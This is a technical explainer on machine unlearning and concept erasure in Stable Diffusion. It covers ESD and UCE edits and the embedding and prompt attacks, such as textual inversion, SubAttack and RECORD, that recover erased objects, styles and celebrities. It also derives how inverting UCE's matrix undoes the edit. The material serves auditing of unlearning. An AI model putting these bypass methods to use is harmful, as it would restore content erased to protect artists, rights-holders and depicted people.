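# Does removing a concept from one part of an AI model hold up against attackers who can supply their own embeddings?

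## The parts of a model and what it means to remove something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, such as one person's medical records, a copyrighted cartoon character or a living painter's style. For image generators, this is called concept erasure. The edited generator should no longer draw the chosen object, style or person, but should draw everything else as well as before. Interest began with privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation, and spread to copyright and safety when generative models arrived. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the goal split in two along the way. One aim is to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's parameters (removal), and the other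 is to keep particular content out of its outputs (suppression). A method can achieve either without the other.

Testers usually check whether a concept has been erased by typing its name and looking at the output. But a model converts typed words into several other forms as it processes a request, and many erasure methods edit only one of the parts involved. A tester with access to the model's internals can skip the words and insert vectors (lists of numbers) directly. If the concept then reappears, either it was still in the model or the vectors supplied it. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the parts and a definition of removal that specifies what the tester may manipulate.

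### One prompt through an image generator

Much of the research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022. Its parts are easy to separate because the official release, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, puts the tokenizer, the text encoder, the U-Net, the autoencoder, the scheduler that sets the noise levels, and a safety checker each in its own folder.

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* follows the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through the code. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 49,408 entries. "Puppy" is number 6829. The tokenizer pads the list to 77 positions, and a lookup table then swaps each number for a word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sentence. Context has not played a role yet, so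 "puppy" gets the same word embedding in every prompt.

The text encoder, a transformer network, mixes these vectors. It outputs 77 vectors again, but each also depends on the tokens before it. These are the conditioning embeddings. To show the mixing, the notebook replaces the word embedding for "puppy" with another token's. The output vectors before that position stay the same, all the later ones change, and the picture no longer shows a puppy. The notebook then averages the embeddings for "puppy" and "skunk" and generates an image from the result, although no token in the vocabulary has that average as its embedding. The word embeddings of real tokens are scattered points in a continuous space, and the text encoder will process any point in that space.

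The image starts as random noise in a latent, a compressed form made up of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. The denoiser, here a U-Net with about 860 million parameters (the text encoder has 123 million), takes the noisy latent, the step number and the conditioning embeddings, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The scheduler subtracts some of that noise, and this process repeats for 30 steps in the notebook's first example. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into a 512 × 512 image.

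Text gets into the denoiser through cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current representation of the half-finished image, $\tau(y)$ is the set of conditioning embeddings for prompt $y$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location in the image yields a query, and each conditioning embedding yields a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more the key's paired value contributes to that location. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act directly on the conditioning embeddings, so a method that edits those two matrices changes how the denoiser responds to certain embeddings without changing the layers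 that build shapes and textures.

Training fits the denoiser by a simple loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Training compresses an image to $z$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on the step $t$, gives the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ the noisy result with the image's caption, and penalises the squared difference between the true noise and the denoiser's estimate. Rombach and colleagues train the text encoder and the denoiser together on this loss, but Stable Diffusion does not train its text encoder this way. The model card for an earlier version, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes a fixed text encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, which existed before the generator did. Roughly, then, the denoiser stores what a puppy looks like, and the text encoder stores only how to direct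 the denoiser to it. This explains much of what happens in attacks, although nobody can identify the weights involved.

At generation time the model exaggerates the effect of the prompt. This trick is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the conditioning embeddings $c$ and another with those of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

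$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary prediction; the notebook uses $\alpha=7.5$. One network can make both predictions because CompVis dropped the text from 10% of examples in the last stage of training version 1.4. The denoiser can therefore generate images without a prompt, and an edit to its response to text need not affect that ability.

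### The shorter path of a language model

A language model has fewer separate parts. The tokenizer and lookup table work as before, but the word embeddings go straight into the main stack of layers, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The input embeddings are the natural place for an attacker to insert their own, because there is no second network that receives conditioning embeddings.

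Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the test as maximising

$$P\left(c \mid \text{embed}(x_p)\oplus \text{embed}(x_s)\right),$$

where $x_p$ is an ordinary question, $c$ is the answer that the model should have unlearned, and $\oplus$ means placing one after the other. The question stays fixed. The tester adjusts only the appended vectors, a soft prompt, until the answer becomes likely.

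The formula contains $c$, so the tester must already have the answer to search for it. The same holds for image generators. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which learns a new word embedding from a few pictures of the concept. A success in either test is hard to interpret because the tester supplies samples of what was supposed to be removed.

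### What a tester may control

The following levels run roughly from least to most access, and each normally includes the ones above it.

| Level of access | What the tester sets | What still stands between the tester and the output |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The words of the prompt | Every part of the model |
| Word embeddings | Vectors at the input of the text encoder or language model | The text encoder and the denoiser, or all the language model's layers |
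| Conditioning embeddings | Vectors at the entrance of the denoiser | The denoiser and the decoder |
| Starting noise and internal activations | The first latent, a half-finished latent, or values between layers | The steps and layers after that point |
| Weights | The parameters themselves | Nothing fixed |

The order is not strict. Many tools let ordinary users choose the random seed, and therefore the starting noise, but accept only text prompts. Anyone who supplies conditioning embeddings (the third row) bypasses the text encoder, so an erasure made only in the text encoder has no effect on them.

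Embedding access, the second and third rows, is a slightly odd position for a real attacker. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the erasure method, and has example images and a fair amount of computing power, but cannot change the weights. They rule out changing the weights because an attacker who could do that would simply train the concept back in. In practice, someone with the file on their own machine can change the weights. The restriction still makes sense for examining a model, because when the weights are fixed, any output must come from the model, the inserted vector, or both together.

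Only the search for a vector requires the weights. The result is a small file that people can share. The Calvin notebook downloads a vector for a style of drawing birds from a public library and uses it in place of "puppy". A service that accepted such uploads would give embedding access to users who don't have the weights.

### Removed or only blocked

A claim of removal therefore needs an access level attached. For a model $M$ and a level $A$, let $C(M,A)$ be the best success rate that any attack at that level reaches within a stated budget of example images, learned vectors, training steps and attempts. Three models matter: the original, the edited one, and a never-trained baseline, meaning a comparable model that never saw the material. The concept counts as removed at level $A$ if

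$$C(M_{\text{edited}},A)\le C(M_{\text{never}},A).$$

A concept counts as only blocked if $C(M_{\text{edited}},\text{text})$ is low while $C(M_{\text{edited}},\text{embeddings})$ stays near the original model's value. "Removed" here depends only on what the finished model can produce, whereas removal in Bogen and colleagues' sense concerns what went into training.

Pham and colleagues' erasure of French horns is a clear case of blocking. They used Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which recalculates cross-attention weights in a single step. An image classifier found a French horn in 99.3% of the original model's images for the French horn prompt, in 0.4% after the edit, and in 99.4% when the edited model was given a learned word embedding. For golf balls, the corresponding figures were 96.2%, 0.2% and 18.6%, so the concept was neither blocked nor clearly removed. Interpreting the 18.6% would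 require knowing how often a learned embedding produces golf balls from a model trained without images of them, and Pham and colleagues trained no such model.

Because $C is defined by the best attack, any measured value is a lower bound that a stronger attack can raise. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports several tests of the same edited models, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. With UCE, the concept appeared in 4.4% of images when the prompt was its name, in 26.8% under UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts, and in 71.2% with learned embeddings. With gradient ascent, which trains the denoiser to make the concept less likely, the rate was 0.6% for both the name and learned embeddings. Those two results alone would suggest that the concept had been removed, but the prompt search produced it in 6.5% of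 images.

Two small checks on image generators suggest that a learned word embedding cannot supply everything by itself. Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and textual inversion produced worse zeros with that model. Textual inversion also did worse with film characters that rarely occur in Stable Diffusion's training data than with ones that occur often. Both results rest on looking at the pictures.

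The evidence for language models is much less reassuring. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark of facts about invented authors and measured how many learned vectors an attacker needed to extract each answer, with fewer vectors meaning an easier extraction. A Llama 2 model that had learned the facts needed 2.95 on average, versions that had then unlearned them needed 3.06 to 3.40, and a version that had never seen them needed 3.07. If that count stands in for the success rate, six of the seven edits meet the definition above and the seventh, at 3.06, just misses it. But the unedited model misses it by only a little more, and Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of these models. The comparison is informative only when the original and never-trained models differ to begin with.

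### Why retraining is the reference, and why developers edit parts instead

The never-trained baseline comes from a strict definition of unlearning in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), which requires that learning a data point and then unlearning it yield the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition uses distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Models trained on different data can also, in principle, end with the same weights, so inspecting the weights cannot prove that a model has forgotten something. Proof must come from the unlearning procedure. The most convincing one is to retrain from scratch without the data, since data that was never used in training cannot have shaped the result.

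Exact unlearning keeps this guarantee, by full retraining or by a shortcut with the same effect. Bourtoule and colleagues' shortcut splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a deletion request requires retraining only one model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a marked loss of accuracy. Developers also have to plan for this shortcut before training starts. Approximate unlearning requires only that the edited model be close to a retrained one, ideally within a bounded error. Concept erasure and nearly all unlearning of language models are approximate, and most of the methods have no proven bound.

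A never-trained baseline is less reliable when the target is a concept, because the developer has to decide which files contain it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data left out unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. He also appears in people's personal photographs. If the developer leaves files like these in the baseline's training data, the baseline may still produce the concept, which makes the edited model look better than it is.

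The most obvious reason developers edit a model rather than retrain it is that retraining takes so much computation. According to CompVis, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 1.17 million training steps across its stages, and developers don't want to repeat that each time a painter objects. Retraining also isn't certain to work. *ActErase* (2026), which proposes an editing method, notes that concepts may still get in through seemingly harmless prompts, so a developer might have to retrain more than once.

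The parts can also be trained separately and reused. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder once to reuse it across many generators, and Stable Diffusion used a pretrained text encoder. A developer can edit one component and keep the rest, and developers of other systems with the same component could adopt the edit.

Another reason to edit only one part of a model is the hope of doing less damage to unrelated concepts. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models still drew those concepts recognisably 75.0% of the time after UCE, but only 52.2% of the time after gradient ascent. UCE was also the one that learned embeddings got round. The choice of part may not explain the difference in damage, however. The same comparison included two variants of Erased Stable Diffusion, one that adjusts only the cross-attention layers and one that adjusts the U-Net more widely. They did almost equally well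 on unrelated concepts (71.3% and 70.4%), yet learned embeddings brought the erased concept back in 65.9% of images for the narrow variant and 31.8% for the wide one.

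## Edits to the denoiser and the learned words that get round them

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and UCE both change how the denoiser responds to a concept's name, ESD by further training and UCE by solving an equation. Both date from 2023, and researchers still used them as baselines in 2026. UCE's equation is simple enough that researchers can work out mathematically whether the concept is still in the model, but for ESD the only evidence comes from experiments.

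### ESD: training away from a name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, set out to make images of a concept $c$ less likely without collecting any pictures of it. They define the edited model's distribution over images $x$ as

$$P_{\theta}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the edit. $P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that the label $c$ fits the image. Dividing by it lowers the share of images that fit the label well.

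A denoiser does not output probabilities, but its noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, so the formula turns into a training target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the resulting loss out in full:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

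The term in square brackets is the difference that the concept's name makes to the original model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this difference at generation time, and ESD trains the edited model to subtract it instead. Training takes 1,000 steps and requires the developer to supply only the name. At each step, the edited model produces a half-finished image from the name, and a frozen copy of the original makes two predictions for that image, one with the name and one without. The optimiser then adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its prediction closer to the target.

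This strongly affects the images people get when they type that name. If the training fits perfectly and leaves the prediction for an empty prompt unchanged, then with $\eta=1$ and a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler pushes the image away from the concept by 7.5 times the difference in brackets. But $c$ is the embedding of one short prompt, and the loss doesn't directly constrain how the denoiser responds to other vectors.

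ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the U-Net's other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for painting styles, because removing Van Gogh with ESD-u also changed the work of other painters. For objects they used ESD-u. When they prompted for an erased object, an image classifier recognised it in 12.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. For the nine objects they had not erased, recognition fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to remove, and the classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of images. The edited model sometimes left out the crosses but kept the building. Gandikota and colleagues nonetheless describe the erasure as permanent and impossible to circumvent, even for a user with the weights.

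### UCE: solving for new keys and values

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip training altogether. For each key or value matrix in the cross-attention layers, they choose the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

$E$ lists the concepts to erase, each with a replacement $c_i^{*}$. An artist's name might get the word "art", for example. $P$ lists the concepts to preserve. The first sum is small when the new matrix treats the erased name as the old one treated the replacement, and the second is small when everything on the preservation list comes out as before. The minimum has an exact solution:

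$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^{*}c_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse on the right exists only if the listed vectors span the whole embedding space. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by also preserving every coordinate axis with a weight $\lambda$. This adds $\lambda W_{\text{old}}$ to the first bracket and $\lambda I$ to the second, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

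A UCE edit takes less than a minute. On the same ten objects used to test ESD, erasing one object cut recognition of it to 2.6% and left recognition of the others at 79.8%, slightly higher than with the original model. UCE could also erase about 100 artists at once before image quality suffered. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and works with any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

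### Why UCE leaves the concept in the denoiser

In UCE's solution, $W_{\text{old}}$ stands at the left of every term in the first bracket. It therefore factors out:

$$W=W_{\text{old}}M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_i^{*}c_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

$M$ depends only on text embeddings and $\lambda$, not on the denoiser's weights, so the same $M$ applies to the keys and values of every layer. A UCE-edited generator is therefore the original denoiser with one extra matrix between it and the text encoder. Gandikota and colleagues don't describe the edit this way or report what follows from it, but the derivation needs only their formula.

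If $M$ has an inverse, a tester can feed in $M^{-1}c$ in place of $c$:

$$W\,(M^{-1}c)=W_{\text{old}}\,M\,M^{-1}c=W_{\text{old}}\,c.$$

Every edited layer then computes the same keys and values as before the edit. If the edit covers all the cross-attention layers, and the tester applies $M^{-1}$ to all 77 conditioning embeddings of the prompt and all 77 of the empty prompt, the edited model produces the same image as the original would from the same noise.

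$M$ will nearly always have an inverse. Take the simplest case, with one erased concept and nothing preserved except the coordinate axes, which is how Gandikota and colleagues erased objects. Then

$$M=I+\frac{(c^{*}-c)\,c^{T}}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^{2}},\qquad \det M=\frac{\lambda+c\cdot c^{*}}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^{2}}.$$

The determinant is zero only if $c\cdot c^{*} = -\lambda$. The first formula also shows that the edit changes little, because it only shifts an input along the direction from $c$ to $c^{*}$, in proportion to the input's overlap with $c$. Inputs at right angles to $c$, which span 767 of the 768 dimensions, pass through unchanged.

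Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let embeddings have two components, with the erased concept at $c=(1,0)$, its replacement at $c^{*}=(0,\,0.125)$ and $\lambda=0.25$. The formula gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This sends $(1,0)$ to $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and keeps $(0,1)$ where it is. A user who types the name now gives the denoiser 0.2 of the concept and 0.1 of the replacement. If a tester inserts $(5,\,-0.5)$ instead, the 5 makes up for the shrinking, since $0.2\times5=1$, and the $-0.5$ cancels the replacement, since $0.1\times5-0.5=0$, so the denoiser receives $(1,0)$ again.

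The tester computes $M^{-1}c$ from only the embeddings of the words and the value of $\lambda$, without any picture of the concept. If French horns come back this way, the attack cannot have supplied them. The concept was therefore still in the model after UCE, at least at the level of conditioning embeddings.

A learned word embedding, however, must first pass through the text encoder, which may have no input that yields $M^{-1}c$. In the example, the required vector is five times as long as the original, but CLIP's text encoder ends with a normalisation step that keeps the lengths of its outputs within a limited range. With a single word embedding, the attacker also has only 768 numbers to adjust in order to control that word's output vector and all the later ones. The attack may not need an exact match, though, and finding out how close it can get requires a search.

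### Searching for the word

Gal and colleagues developed textual inversion, the usual search method, for personalisation, so that people could put their own cat or teapot into a generated scene. It can also be used to audit an edited model.

1. The tester collects example pictures of the erased concept. Gal and colleagues typically used three to five.
2. The tester adds a placeholder token, $S_*$, to the vocabulary and gives it a starting vector, such as the word embedding of "sculpture" for a particular statue.
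3. The program picks one picture, compresses it to a latent, adds a random amount of noise and places the token in a stock caption such as "A photo of $S_*$".
4. The text encoder processes the caption, the denoiser predicts the noise, and the program measures the squared error.
5. The program traces that error back through the denoiser and the text encoder, and adjusts the placeholder's vector to reduce it. All the weights stay fixed. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, 5,000 times in the original work.

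In symbols, the search looks for

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_v))\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $y_v$ is the caption with $v$ in the placeholder's position. This is the loss that originally trained the denoiser, with the vector as the only thing that can change. The tester can then use $S_*$ like any other word, for instance in "a painting of $S_*$ on a beach".

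### What Pham and colleagues recovered

Pham and colleagues ran this search, which they call Concept Inversion, on seven erasure methods that had appeared in the first nine months of 2023. As in the threat model described earlier, the attacker can read the weights but not change them. Five of the methods edit weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. Forget-Me-Not reduces the denoiser's attention to the concept's words. Ablating Concepts trains the model to produce a substitute when given the concept's name, and Selective Amnesia does something similar while protecting weights that matter for other concepts. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, only steer the sampler.

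For objects, Pham and colleagues used 30 example pictures and 1,000 steps of search, then had a classifier label 500 images per object. On average across the seven methods, the classifier found the erased object in 9.9% of images when the prompt contained its name and in 57.9% when the prompt contained the learned word. The two methods that steer the sampler raise both averages. For the five that edit weights, the rate rose from 3.5% to 50.0%, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. The table gives some individual results for those five, with the rate for the name first and the learned word second.

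| Object | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Forget-Me-Not | Ablating Concepts | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0 → 81.6% | 0.4 → 99.4% | 0.0 → 59.0% | 0.0 → 66.6% | 0.2 → 87.0% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0 → 94.2% | 1.6 → 94.2% | 2.0 → 93.4% | 0.0 → 92.4% | 22.6 → 78.6% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0 → 28.6% | 0.2 → 18.6% | 22.6 → 74.4% | 0.0 → 28.4% | 3.0 → 49.0% |
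| Church | 79.6% | 0.8 → 87.4% | 10.0 → 82.2% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.4 → 72.6% | 56.2 → 65.6% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.2 → 48.2% | 0.0 → 69.6% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 32.6% | 0.0 → 8.2% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2 → 6.2% | 0.0 → 2.8% | 0.2 → 8.8% | 0.0 → 4.2% | 0.6 → 6.2% |
| Average of all ten | 77.9% | 0.2 → 60.1% | 2.9 → 59.4% | 3.9 → 44.6% | 0.04 → 45.5% | 10.6 → 40.3% |

Recovery rates have to be read against the unedited model's scores in the first column. The learned word's recovery rate for cassette players was only 6.2%, but the classifier recognised just 6.4% of the unedited model's cassette players, so the attack restored nearly all of the original performance. For churches, the learned word scored higher under ESD and UCE than the word "church" did on the unedited model. A vector tuned on photographs of churches can be a better prompt than the word "church", so part of a recovery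 rate can reflect the tuning. To measure that part, a tester would also have to learn a word on the unedited model.

The algebra largely clarifies how to interpret the 18.6% rate for golf balls under UCE. If $M$ has an inverse, UCE leaves the denoiser fully able to draw golf balls, so either the search failed or the text encoder could not produce a suitable vector. A low score from a learned word is therefore weak evidence that the concept was removed.

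Some of the concepts erased with Forget-Me-Not did not come back under attack, but these results are hard to interpret. Church and English springer stayed at exactly 0.0%, and chain saw reached only 0.2%. Pham and colleagues note that models which resisted the attack can also produce poor images for unrelated prompts. In their example, an image prompted for Van Gogh's style was full of artifacts. Forget-Me-Not's developers had published no training settings for objects, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the settings themselves until the concept's name stopped working. They may have pushed the settings too far in these cases. The zeros could mean that the concept was destroyed, that the model was damaged more generally, or that the attack failed to find a working embedding.

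Results for people and styles followed the same pattern. The paper's text gives a celebrity detector's average accuracy for two film actors as 8.2% with the name and 67.1% with the learned word, but the figures in its table put the second average at 65.6%. For styles, 50 participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that an image shared a painter's style. Images from the erased models averaged 1.31. Learned words raised the average to 3.7, which was higher than the rating for the unedited model's own imitations.

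Pham and colleagues also took learned words for Van Gogh's style from edited models and used them in the original model, where they again produced the style. In a separate test, learned words combined with new scenes about as well in edited models as in the original. This second result makes it less likely that the learned words merely encode a few particular pictures.

### Stronger and stranger embedding attacks

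Later studies report higher recovery rates than Pham and colleagues, but the rates are hard to compare because the studies use different detectors and their edits differ even when they share a name. For example, when the prompt simply asked for a church, ESD's developers still found one in 54.2% of images, while Pham and colleagues found one in 0.8% with their copy of ESD.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, learned a separate word embedding for each reference image. The images, generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, covered ten everyday categories such as airplanes and dogs. An embedding fitted to a single picture doesn't have to capture as general an idea of an airplane, which may partly explain the attack's success rates above 90%.

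Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, wanted learned words that people could read. Their attack, SubAttack, builds each one as a weighted sum of the vocabulary's existing word embeddings,

$$v_{\text{att}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,$$

and a small network learns the weights $\alpha_i$ using the same noise-prediction loss. The program then subtracts from every vocabulary vector its component along $v_{\text{att}}$ and searches again, until it has five attack words at right angles to each other. An attack counts as successful if any of the five works. On an ESD model without churches, SubAttack succeeded on 91.3% of attempts and Pham and colleagues' method on 82.0%, though having five chances may account for some of that lead.

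The words with the largest weights are related to the erased concept. For "church" they include "kirk", the Scottish word for one, and names from the Bible. For "garbage truck" they include "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill", even on an ESD model that drew a garbage truck for only 4% of ordinary prompts. This suggests that the edit suppressed the obvious word more than related words. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the vocabulary has 64 times as many words as the embedding space has dimensions. Sums of that many vectors can reach a great many points, and other combinations of words may produce the same vector.

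Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, bypassed the text encoder and learned conditioning embeddings directly. They tried two losses. One, as in textual inversion, compares the edited model's prediction with the true noise. The other compares it with the prediction that the unedited model makes for the concept's name:

$$\tilde L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,z}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert_2^2\right].$$

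For a UCE edit, applying $M^{-1}$ to the name's embeddings would make this second loss exactly zero. Their search did not use $M^{-1}$, but it came close to full recovery on the model from which UCE had removed Van Gogh, reaching 91.4% with the first loss and 98.4% with the second.

| Attack | Target | What the tester learns | ESD, name → attack | UCE, name → attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Ten objects | One word embedding per object | 0.2 → 60.1% | 2.9 → 59.4% |
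| Weng and colleagues | Ten everyday categories | One word embedding per picture | 26.5 → 91.1% | 18.5 → 90.4% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Church | Five word embeddings | 9.3 → 91.3% | 6.6 → 82.7% |
| Beerens and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | Full sets of conditioning embeddings | 3.4 → 99.8% | 52.8 → 98.4% |

Beerens and colleagues also started searches from many random prompts and report that a successful conditioning embedding lay close to every starting point they sampled. They take this to mean that edited models are vulnerable almost everywhere. The result may be due as much to the attack as to the models, because a full set of conditioning embeddings has 77 × 768 = 59,136 adjustable numbers, which gives the search a lot of room to describe a picture. Some models resisted better than others. With ScissorHands, an edit known for lowering image quality, the attack recovered the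 erased church in 22.8% of attempts under the first loss and 64.6% under the second.

The same researchers showed that attackers do not always need embedding access. Their main attack, RECORD, searches for 64 ordinary tokens, one position at a time, and keeps a change only if it lowers the loss. The search required the model's weights, but anyone could type the resulting prompts, which are gibberish. These prompts recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 64.0% of images and from UCE in 97.6%.

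### Does erasure work as an input filter?

Pham and colleagues suspect that all seven methods in effect filter inputs, blocking the concept's name and similar prompts but leaving the concept in the model, where other embeddings can still reach it. They are right about UCE, because $M$ filters inputs as they enter the denoiser and UCE leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

ESD fits the description of a filter less well. For objects, Pham and colleagues used ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged and edits the layers around them. Those layers help draw every image, so ESD-u can't literally be a filter, but it resembles one because its loss uses only the concept's name. Recovery also fell short of the unedited model on average (60.1% against 77.9%), and ESD-u is known to damage other objects. The edit may therefore have removed some of the ability to draw the erased object,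 but the experiments can't show how much.

The transfer of learned words to the unedited model is weaker evidence than Pham and colleagues suggest. The unedited model could always draw the concept, so its response to a good description of a church doesn't show what the edited model kept. Pham and colleagues treat transfer as further evidence that the methods only remap the concept. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose learned words also worked on the unedited model more than 80% of the time, conclude that the edited models inherited what remains of the concept from it. Transfer does make it less likely that the learned vectors exploit a quirk of the edited weights and have nothing to do with the concept's ordinary meaning.

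Transfer in the other direction is more informative. Weng and colleagues learned words on the unedited model and inserted them into the edited ones. These words worked much less often than words learned on the edited models: 41.2% compared with 91.1% for ESD, and 35.7% compared with 90.4% for UCE. The gap should have been small if the edits blocked only the exact name, so they must also cover a region around the name. An attacker does better by searching on the edited model for a way past that region. Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning the words raised the rates to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, so the region has limits. With Receler, an edit trained against adversarial prompts, words from the unedited model worked only 12.4% of the time, but words learned on the edited model still worked 56.0% of the time.

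More recent papers make a weaker version of Pham and colleagues' claim. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) states that an edit that appears to erase a concept may block the model's usual route to it without fully removing it. The paper distinguishes edits that disrupt guidance towards the concept from edits that make the concept itself less likely. UCE is clearly the first kind. Gradient ascent, which resisted learned embeddings in Lu and colleagues' tests but made the model much worse at generating unrelated concepts, looks more like the second. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes how attackers have moved on to inputs other than text, such as the starting noise.

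All the recovery rates above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not carry over to newer generators. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), attacks designed for Stable Diffusion recovered very little from edited versions of Flux, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer. An attack designed for Flux brought the erased concepts back by reactivating the attention that the edits had suppressed. Without it, the first result could have been mistaken for successful erasure.

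## Edits to the text encoder, which leave the denoiser unchanged

UCE works like an extra matrix between the text encoder and the denoiser. A developer can also edit the text encoder itself. Such edits often take little compute, and the edited encoder also works in other generators that use the same encoder. But they block a concept only when a request passes through the encoder, and a tester who can supply embeddings directly can sometimes bypass it.

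### What causal tracing located

Much of the case for editing the encoder comes from experiments by Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023). In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion that carry information about objects, styles, colours and actions. Their method, causal tracing, starts by generating a picture from a caption such as "A photo of an apple in a room". They then add random noise to the word embedding for "apple", and the picture stops matching the caption. Next, they keep the noise but copy in the values of a single layer from the ordinary run. If the apple comes back, that layer counts as causal. They repeated this for more than a thousand captions, judging the images by CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a caption.

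In the denoiser, the causal layers were scattered and differed between attributes. For instance, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Its only causal layer for any attribute was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh").

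The experiment shows that if this layer's output is clean, the rest of the encoder can still produce conditioning embeddings that the denoiser responds to correctly. This does not establish that the encoder stores its knowledge of Van Gogh in that layer. The method may also partly explain why the effect appears in the first layer, since the noise enters at the input and the first layer is the earliest place to repair the damage.

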